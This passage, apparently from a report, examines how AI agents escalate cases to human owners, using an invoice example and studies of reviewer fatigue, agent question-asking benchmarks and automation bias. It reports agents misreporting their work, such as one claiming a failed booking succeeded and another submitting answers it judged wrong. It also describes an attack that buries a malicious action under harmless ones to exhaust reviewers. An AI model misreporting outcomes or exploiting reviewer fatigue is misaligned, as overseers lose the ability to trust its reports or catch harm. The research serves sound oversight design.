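The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan chose mostly hard cases and was the only person to label them, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that reach a cut-off go to the reviewer, so lowering the cut-off raises the escalation rate.

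The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews and a fifth of them after 65. A dangerous action can therefore get through because the software allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more often reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

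| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The study had no human subjects, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation shows that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, full escalation is not the safest policy. Measuring how steeply real reviewers decline would require studies of people. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, which is unrealistic. It also never recovers during the session, which may be too pessimistic for reviewers who take breaks.

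The rates of 64% and 72% are not targets for other agents, because two thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, compared with one in 200 of the invoices. An invoice agent that referred 64% of its work would send the owner 1,280 cases a day.

The fatigue curve does add missed errors to the workload calculation. Suppose it applied to the invoice owner with a capacity of 25, and the nine real cases were spread evenly through her day. With 49 referrals, she would wrongly approve about one of the nine. With 29, she would miss one roughly every two or three weeks. Halving the false alarms would then prevent a wrong payment nearly every day, as well as saving the three hours. This is only an illustration, because nobody has fitted the curve to people who review invoices. Turan also excludes bank fraud from the argument because the truth eventually comes out, so a company can measure whether the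 person or the software predicts it better. That would show which is better on average, but an owner could still outperform the software in the morning and do worse than it by late afternoon.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulates an attacker who hides a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the software escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it escalates 26%, the attack starts to work only after about 100. A fraudster could try the same thing on the invoice company by sending a batch of odd but genuine invoices just before the false one.

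Turan took the idea of a tiring expert from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated experts improve as they warm up, then decline as they handle more cases, and start afresh the next day. The system learns to send hard cases to the expert early in a session and to the AI late in the session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) assumes no particular performance curve and estimates the expert's current reliability from her recent record of right and wrong answers. For an escalation owner, that record would often arrive too late, since the company may not learn for weeks that she approved a fraudulent payment.

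Both systems choose between the expert and the AI. A company has better choices when the owner is tired, because it can hold the suspect payment until morning or send it to her deputy. Letting the agent decide a case it has already failed to settle makes sense only if the case can't wait and nobody else is available.

### Policy conflicts and authority

The cost rule works only when the agent's decision can be right or wrong. With the suspect bank account it can, because the supplier either changed banks or didn't. When the early-payment discount conflicts with the supplier dispute, there is no right answer until somebody with authority decides which rule gives way. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents conflicting instructions from sources of equal standing, scores no answer as correct for this reason. It also argues, as a value judgement rather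 than a finding, that an agent should disclose such a contradiction, because a user can't correct a choice she never saw.

One could reply that an agent can treat a policy conflict as a prediction about the manager, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the one the human would prefer. If the agent can predict with 99% accuracy that she would pay the disputed supplier, it clears the 97.5% threshold and should pay. That is reasonable once she has agreed to let the agent follow her past decisions, but without her agreement, an accurate prediction doesn't give the agent permission. The head of purchasing might also decide the same case differently, and predicting the manager's wishes accurately doesn't show which of them the agent should follow.

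The company therefore has to decide first which cases the agent may settle at all, and apply the cost rule only within those. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that follows this order when it works out what a user's request permits. A confident reading of the request can narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them, so high confidence would not entitle the invoice agent to settle a policy conflict.

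*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) also separates an AI's authority from its confidence. In its model, an organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from an established process, and the weight given to the AI depends not only on its stated confidence but also on its track record and the risk. This suits an investment portfolio, where a fund can follow the AI's recommendation partway, but not a payment to a suspect account, where sending half the money makes little sense.

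The distinction is also useful after an escalation. An agent that often stops for lack of evidence may need better data, but if it often stops because two policies conflict, someone has to rewrite the policies. The labels in the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* would let a company tell the two apart.

### Rare, very expensive mistakes

The $600 is an average, and a few very large losses can raise it sharply. Suppose most wrong payments cost $600, but one in 1,000 exposes the company to a $1 million loss. The average cost of a mistake rises to about $1,600 and the threshold to 99.1%. If the figure is one in 100, the average is about $10,600 and the threshold is 99.86%. The tolerable error rate has then dropped from 2.5% to 0.14%. A company that has seen only thirty wrong payments cannot tell which of these thresholds is correct.

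It also could not easily check whether the agent meets the stricter one. An agent with an error rate of 0.14% makes one or two mistakes in 1,000 invoices, so telling it apart from an agent with twice that rate would require checking many thousands of payments.

The rule also moves towards referring everything when missed dangers are weighted far more heavily than false alarms. Turan counts a blocked-category action that the software lets through as 50 times worse than a false alarm. With that weighting, the policy with the lowest total penalty on the 125 hard actions was to "escalate almost everything", and the only way to miss no dangerous action was to flag practically every safe one as well. Turan chose the ratio of 50 and acknowledges that a lower one would give a different result.

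In such cases, changing the costs is better than adjusting the threshold. A cap on any single payment removes the million-dollar outcome. A delay during which the company can still cancel a transfer might cut the cost of a typical mistake from $600 to $150, which would lower the threshold to 90%. A fixed rule, such as holding every payment to a new account, handles any remaining rare danger better than a very precise probability threshold.

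### When there is no usable probability

A language model will state a probability if someone asks for one, but it may have no basis for the number. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to apply the cost rule and gave it an outside estimate of its accuracy for each case. It then made the right choice almost every time. When they took the estimate away, the model made up its own, typically between 75% and 85%, and carried out the rest of the calculation correctly. In cases where a mistake cost four times as much as a review, its choices were right only 48% to 68% of the time. (How untrained models decide when to escalate is a separate experimental question, and they differ widely.)

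Shaikh argues that the probability has to be learned from past runs with known outcomes, because a model's internal signs of uncertainty are only raw evidence and the model can be confidently wrong. In Shaikh's analysis, the error in the learned estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The invoice company sees ten real boundary cases a day, so it would need about a month to collect 200, and those 200 would have to cover several kinds of problem.

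A company doesn't need the agent's own estimate if it measures error rates by type of payment. Suppose staff check 400 payments to accounts that suppliers have used for more than a year, and find no mistakes. The true error rate for that type is then probably below 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which is well below the 2.5% that the cost rule allows for a $600 mistake. For $20,000 invoices the rule allows only 0.075%, and the company would need about 4,000 checks with no mistakes to show that the error rate is that low. Until then, a person should approve those payments, however sure the agent is.

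## Experiments on whether agents refer the right cases

In experiments published in 2026, language models differed widely in how readily they referred a case to a person, and agents with incomplete instructions usually guessed instead of asking. This is a problem for any company that relies on the agent to recognise boundary cases. But most of the experiments tested something simpler than the invoice agent's work, and none reported how often an agent stops a suspicious payment.

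### How sure a model has to be

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the cost rule, also tested how eight models decide when to escalate. They used records of people's actual choices: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model predicted what the person had chosen, given a hint from a simple statistical model, such as that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, the model saw its own prediction and either acted on it or escalated. Because the hint gave every model the likely accuracy of a prediction, the remaining differences between models mostly reflect how willing each was to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalates half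 the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

The figures above 100% come from fitting a straight line to the results. They mean the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Size does not predict the threshold, because the larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalates less readily.

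If the invoice agent were right about 90% of the time and these thresholds carried over, an agent built on GPT-5-nano would refer about half of its invoices, or 1,000 a day, and one built on GPT-5-mini would refer far fewer. A company that switched between them to improve quality or save money could drastically change its escalation owner's workload without changing any instructions. It should therefore measure the escalation rate again whenever it changes the model.

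Nobody had told the models what a mistake would cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. A threshold of 53% is right if a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 91% if it costs about 11 times as much. The invoice company's mistakes cost 40 times as much as a review, so six of the eight models would act alone too often there and the other two would refer too many cases.

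DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy (80%) was close to its real accuracy (78%), but it was 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. The inference is indirect, though, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so something besides accuracy also affected their choices.

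### Stating the cost of a mistake

In the next test, the researchers told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate whenever the accuracy is below 75%. The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models wrote out before answering.

| Share of choices that follow the cost rule | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
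| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model predicted more accurately but also escalated less. Each model improved considerably with both changes, although GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight. Stating the costs takes one sentence in the agent's instructions, so the invoice company should try it with any model that can reason at length.

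Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to apply the cost rule. With the hint, it made almost no mistakes, even on the film choices, which were not in its training data.

Without the hint, when the model had to make up the accuracy figures, its score fell to about 84%. Even that overstates the model's ability, because it is an average over cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, nearly any guess about accuracy leads the model to escalate, which is usually correct. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends more on the guess, its scores were much lower.

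This matters outside the laboratory because an agent processing invoices isn't told its chance of being right. Checks on past payments could supply that figure for familiar types of invoice, but not for a new kind of fraud.

The experiment also made the agent's job easier by asking the model, at the end of every trial, whether to act or escalate. An invoice agent has to realise in the middle of its work, without being asked, that it should consider escalating.

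### Tasks with something missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such questions in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Scale AI, the company behind the test, calls this skill "selective escalation" on its web page *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which means recognising a gap that the agent can't fill by exploring or inferring, and asking a targeted question about it.

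The team started with 150 software-engineering tasks and 150 database queries that strong models can usually complete. Human experts then removed or confused three to five essential pieces of information in each task. They call these gaps blockers, and there are three types:

- **Missing information (42%).** A query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but nothing defines quick.
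- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A query covers "countries in the Middle East", and people draw up that list differently.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A request for statistics on schools in northern California names schools in southern California.

Every blocker has one correct answer. The agent cannot find or reasonably guess it, but can ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the missing answer or "irrelevant question".

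With full information, the four models in the main experiment completed 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they completed 4% to 24%. Of the models that Trinh and colleagues added later, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 27% and GPT-5.5 reached 29%.

These pass rates understate how often agents notice a blocker, because missing one fails the whole task. On the database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers. If it had found each of four blockers independently at that rate, it would have found all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, compared with its actual pass rate of 39%. The 61% is more informative for an escalation owner, since her cases mostly arrive one at a time. The agent still missed nearly two in five blockers on the database queries and about two in three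 on the software tasks.

To measure how well an agent asks, Trinh and colleagues combine two figures. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low whenever either is low, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers has a recall of 80%, but its precision is about 8% and its score is under 15%.

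| Model | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 18% | 56% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 53% | 34% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 39% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 40% | 44% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 36% | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which would not suit the invoice company, where a missed case costs 40 times as much as a needless question. The precision figures are probably also higher than a company like this would see. Every task in the benchmark contains blockers, while 199 of every 200 invoices need no question, which leaves far more opportunities for false alarms.

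### Why agents fail to ask

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. When the GPT models failed, they had mostly acted on false beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" even though the documentation stated that it did not exist in the live database. An instruction to ask when unsure would do little for such an agent, because nothing in its work shows any doubt.

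Claude Opus 4.6 often failed differently, sometimes writing in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitting an answer anyway. On the database queries, with the simulated human available, it pursued the wrong goal or invented information in 20 failures. In 8 of those, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests a simple safeguard in which software scans the agent's reasoning for statements that the task is impossible and holds the action, even if the agent has not asked for help.

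In another test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the simulated human but no access to the databases, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A company that screens only the agent's instructions before work starts would therefore miss most gaps. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself. A company can likewise search its written rules for conflicts before the agent pays anything.

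### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it had better recall and precision on 30 new tasks and completed more of them. A model trained only on database queries also improved at software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks improved at database queries, so the training seems to have taught more than where one kind of request tends to be vague.

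The rewards include a penalty for wasting the human's time. In a task with four blockers, finding one adds 0.55 points in total and a wasted question subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a blocker is above about 15%. The invoice company would want its agent to ask at a chance of 1 in 40, so it would have to change the rewards. It would also need hundreds of realistic cases with known answers, and 30 test tasks are too few to show how a trained agent would handle rare cases.

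### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 74 web browser tasks, such as comparing products, booking a stay or sending an email. A language model played 44 different users. It rewrote each complete instruction as that user might have put it, often leaving out details, and answered up to five questions from the agent. Across nine models, average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the rewritten ones.

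Users left out the most detail when the task was to find information. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other seven models asked in fewer than 5%. When the task was to take an action, those two models asked much more often, in 53.5% and 49.3% of runs.

Asking often isn't evidence of good judgement. GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 21.1% of the information tasks even when it had the complete instruction, so whether it asked depended little on whether anything was missing. Of the 609 questions from all nine models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were unrelated to the task's requirements.

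Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not help either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, its completion of the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks with complete instructions, completion fell from 58% to 47%. Part of the problem was that the simulated users often invented details. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant and was told 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. An escalation owner would usually know such facts or could look them up, so the experiment doesn't rule out that asking a competent person would help.

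Agents were much better at stopping when the user had told them to. On action tasks, they asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review something first and in 16% of runs where the user wanted them to go ahead. This supports writing down the cases that must wait, as the cyber agencies recommend, instead of leaving them to the agent's judgement.

Of 343 action runs that scored worse than the original instruction, 138 ended with the agent correctly stopping because the user had asked for a draft or a review. The automatic checker marked these runs as failures because the agent had not sent or booked anything. Training agents to do well on tests scored this way may teach them not to stop.

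### Which boundary cases the tests cover

Policy conflicts have received the most attention. The contradictory blockers of Trinh and colleagues are similar, but the simulated human already knows the correct answer to each. When the company's discount rule conflicts with its dispute rule, the owner may have to create an answer. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests agents on ambiguous retail policies and finds that models resolve the same case differently. It has only 40 tasks and does not compare the models with working customer-service staff. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* records whether an agent follows a remembered fact or a written procedure when the two conflict, and whether it discloses the conflict, though an agent could pay the invoice first and disclose the conflict afterwards.

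A side experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggests that models can recognise some questions that they should not settle themselves. They gave six models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models escalated between 68% and 98% of them. Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% even though it predicted people's choices with 61% accuracy, a level at which it usually acts alone. But a choice between killing pedestrians and killing passengers is easy to recognise as a dilemma, whereas an agent would have to open the dispute record to see that a discounted invoice from a supplier in dispute differs from any other invoice.

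There is less evidence on unexpected states. *KC-Bench* (2026) tests nine models on conflicts between a user's instructions, the model's own knowledge and what the agent finds in its environment. No model did consistently well, and in some simulated cases the agent acted without resolving the conflict. These conflicts resemble a ledger that disagrees with what the agent was told. A mismatch between ledger and bank is harder, because both are company records that the agent would normally trust. In one run by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to book a flight for the wrong year and the passenger form failed, but the agent still told the user that it had arranged the checkout.

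These experiments hardly test unusual transactions. The loan decisions in the first experiment involve money, but they are ordinary applications with a hint attached. The browser tasks include purchases and bookings, but the difficulty is in working out what the user wants, and nobody is trying to deceive the agent. KC-Bench perhaps comes closest to testing a changed bank account, because agents must check whether a person's identity details are consistent. A competent fraudster would make sure they were, so the results for missing information could overstate how well agents would refer fraud cases that someone has made look complete.

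### Asking the user and referring to an owner

Most of these experiments measure whether an agent asks its user for a detail. To refer a case to an escalation owner, an agent also has to choose the right person, wait for a reply before acting, and accept that the answer may be no.

The right person to ask is often not the user. If an employee enters a supplier's new bank details and the agent asks her whether they are correct, she will say yes even if she is mistaken or part of a fraud. The agent has asked a relevant question and might score well on Ask-F1, but if the details are wrong, the payment will still go to the wrong account. In the experiments, the agent could ask only one person, who was simulated by a program.

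The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* separates asking a question from escalating. If a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one, the agent can ask a quick question with set options and a default answer in case nobody replies. If the agent meets conflicting policies or the limit of its authority, it abstains, and the software opens an escalation to the appropriate person or group. A default answer, though reasonable for the quick question, would be dangerous in these cases.

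*SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a measure that is closer to referral. It counts a customer-service reply as correct only if the agent hands over to a human when the conversation warrants it and continues without a handover otherwise. Giving the customer a telephone number does not count as a handover. The measure does not check whether the human who takes over has the authority to decide.

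Some tests of escalation involve no person. In *LEASH* (2026), a weaker model hands a difficult computer task to a stronger one when the weaker model is uncertain. This raised the success rate from 41% to 68% and roughly tripled the cost. A company could use this method to settle difficult invoices before they reach the owner. It would not help with the discount dispute, because a stronger model has no more authority to set aside a company rule than a weaker one. In the Alibaba field experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, customers reached a person, but monitoring software or the supervising worker triggered the handover, so the experiment did not test the agent's judgement.

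The invoice company could run a more relevant test itself by mixing 50 prepared boundary cases of all three kinds into several thousand past invoices in a copy of its systems. It would count how many of the 50 the agent holds, how many ordinary invoices it holds needlessly, and how many cases reach the manager who can decide them. If the agent held 45 of the 50, its true rate of holding such cases would probably be between 79% and 96%. That is precise enough to reject a bad agent, but the company would need several hundred prepared cases to choose between two good ones.

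## Studies of people who review only the exceptions

An escalation owner judges unusual cases without having worked through the ordinary ones. Research on people who work with automation gives some reason to doubt that she will judge well. But most of the measurements come from medicine, and nobody appears to have followed people who decide only the cases that an AI agent refers to them.

### Bainbridge's argument

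The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator gets what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. When the process fails, he has to diagnose the fault and take over, or call someone more experienced. This work is hard and depends on skills that fade without practice, and automation leaves him less opportunity to practice them.

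This describes the invoice company fairly well. The disputed discount, the suspect bank account and the missing payment reach the accounts-payable manager because nobody could write a good rule for them. To judge them, she needs to know what is normal, such as how suppliers usually announce a change of bank. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point for people who monitor automation, arguing that without skill they would not know what they were looking for.

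The comparison is limited because an industrial operator may have to take control of a running process, and Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. The manager, by contrast, decides on a payment that software is already holding, and she can telephone the supplier first. Bainbridge's argument also doesn't show how quickly or how much skill fades.

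### Loss of skill

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Sánchez (2026) describes the study in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all of them. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

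A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the fall, because the patients or the season may have differed too. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In a Norwegian trial, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors became significantly better or worse at finding polyps without AI after a period of using it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. For less experienced doctors,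 the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Six doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their result for experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one.

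An escalation owner is closer to the Polish doctors, because her agent stays in use. But all these doctors kept performing complete procedures, while she might not process an ordinary invoice for years, so she could lose more skill than they did. She could also lose less, because deciding whether a dispute should block a payment depends less on quick perception than finding a polyp does.

### Following wrong advice

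Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
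|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, no patient's care depended on the answers, and real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often this happens at work.

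A high error rate is more realistic for an escalation owner, because an agent refers the cases that are difficult for it. Any recommendation it attaches to them is likely to be wrong more often than its decisions on routine invoices. She also has a reason to trust the agent, because she knows it handles nearly 2,000 other invoices a day without trouble.

Training may not be enough to protect the escalation owner. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model. Those who saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases reasoned less accurately than those who saw none. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors. Having a colleague write the summary might not help either. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by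 a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

How easily the person can check the advice may matter more. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps when its output is easy to check, as with a marked spot on an image, and helps less when checking a conclusion takes as much reasoning as reaching it. On this view, the supplier's old telephone number is more useful in a case file than a well-written paragraph recommending payment.

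### Problems that seldom occur

In the invoice example, one invoice in 200 needs a person. Cancers are about as rare in breast screening. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, detected 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and missed about a quarter of the cancers (a sensitivity of 73.8%). The trial did not vary how common cancer was, so it can't show how many of these misses were due to rarity. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet.

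Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that people search less well where the software has marked nothing.

A finance officer who confirms 1,980 unflagged payments in bulk is in the same position as these readers. An escalation owner never sees those payments, and problems are common in her own queue, where about nine of the 49 daily cases are real problems. But the agent can also leave things out of a case file. If it refers an invoice because of a disputed discount and doesn't mention that the supplier's bank account changed yesterday, she may settle the dispute and send the money to a fraudster. Whatever the reason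 for the referral, every file should therefore show a few basic facts, such as the age of the bank details.

### Repeated requests

A queue can be full of false alarms and still miss real problems. Sánchez cites an independent check of a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of US hospitals had already installed. Over 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of the model's alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The owner's queue is only slightly better, with 82% false alarms.

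Those figures measure the software rather than clinicians' fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite a 2017 study of repeated alerts in clinical software by Ancker and colleagues as evidence that acceptance rates shift as people tire. They argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests also stop paying attention, but their evidence for this "approval fatigue" is thinner. Their four sources include an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, an online encyclopedia with no identified author, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer adds no evidence, because it assumes the decline.

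A tired person is likely to choose the fastest way to clear a request. For a clinician that may mean dismissing an alert, and for an approver, clicking "approve". The invoice company should therefore check which answer is quickest in its own software. If approving a payment takes one click and holding it requires a written reason, tired approvers will be more likely to let fraudulent payments through.

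### What recent work says about agents

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that as an agent does more, the person overseeing it has fewer occasions to look for evidence or question assumptions, and becomes worse at both. They cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own.

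Mitchell and colleagues mainly describe a somewhat different role, that of a user who works with an agent and approves its steps throughout the day. An escalation owner gets fewer requests, which should reduce fatigue, but she has less contact with the work, so loss of skill is a greater concern.

They argue that because developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, careless approvals can teach a system to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. Something similar could happen without training if the company turns the owner's past decisions into rules, as Blycha and colleagues propose. A payment she approved carelessly could then be used as evidence for letting the agent make such payments without asking her.

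*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem. The Australian government commissioned the report from Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and Australia's AI Safety Institute published it in August 2026. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) identifies it as the AI Safety Institute's first publication. The report uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can examine their actions. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the knowledge they need. This can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails, so a clean record is weak evidence that reviewers are doing their job. This account is based on earlier research and contains no new measurements.

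Its practical advice is more specific than Australia's official guidance. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. At the invoice company, the agent would have to wait once the manager reached her maximum, so she would not have to speed up. The New South Wales limit on agents per owner would not have this effect. They also want reviewers to have authority over the agent itself, so that they can stop it, withdraw its access and undo its staged actions.

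Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied how a computational biology laboratory used agents. They conclude that overseers must know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control its behaviour, and intervene in time. An escalation owner is weakest on the second requirement, because she sees nothing until a case arrives and must rely on logs and case files to learn what happened before. Fieldwork in one laboratory can show what people need for oversight, but not how often oversight fails when they lack it. The study is also not fully independent support for Mitchell and colleagues, because Samir Passi is an author of both works.

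### Remedies and whether anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies and cite earlier research for many of them. Reid and colleagues recommend several of the same remedies. Neither group tested any of them on people who decide the cases an agent refers to them.

| Remedy | Research behind it |
|---|---|
| Doing some of the work by hand | No direct test; the Norwegian doctors' results fit the idea that skill returns |
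| Rotating between assisted and unassisted work | A 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems |
| Enforced breaks | Research on rest and vigilance |
| Planting test cases | Studies of airport baggage screeners, as a way to measure performance |
| Recording a view before seeing the AI's | A 2021 experiment on related techniques, which reduced overreliance on AI |
| Checking a sample of routine work | No test on escalation owners |
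| Separating the reviewer from those who gain by approval | Argument only |

People can practise the work and sample the agent's decisions at the same time by processing some ordinary cases by hand. Canada advises departments to have experts occasionally do an agent's tasks themselves, and Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a share of decisions for people. Processing 20 ordinary invoices a day would take the manager 40 minutes and keep her familiar with what they normally look like. It would rarely find a missed case, because the agent pays about 1,951 invoices a day without referring them and only one of those should have gone to her. A random sample of 20 would include such a case about once in 98 working days. The company would also have to free 40 minutes of her day, which her queue already fills.

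Rotating two employees between the queue and ordinary supplier work keeps both in practice and also ensures that the company always has a trained stand-in.

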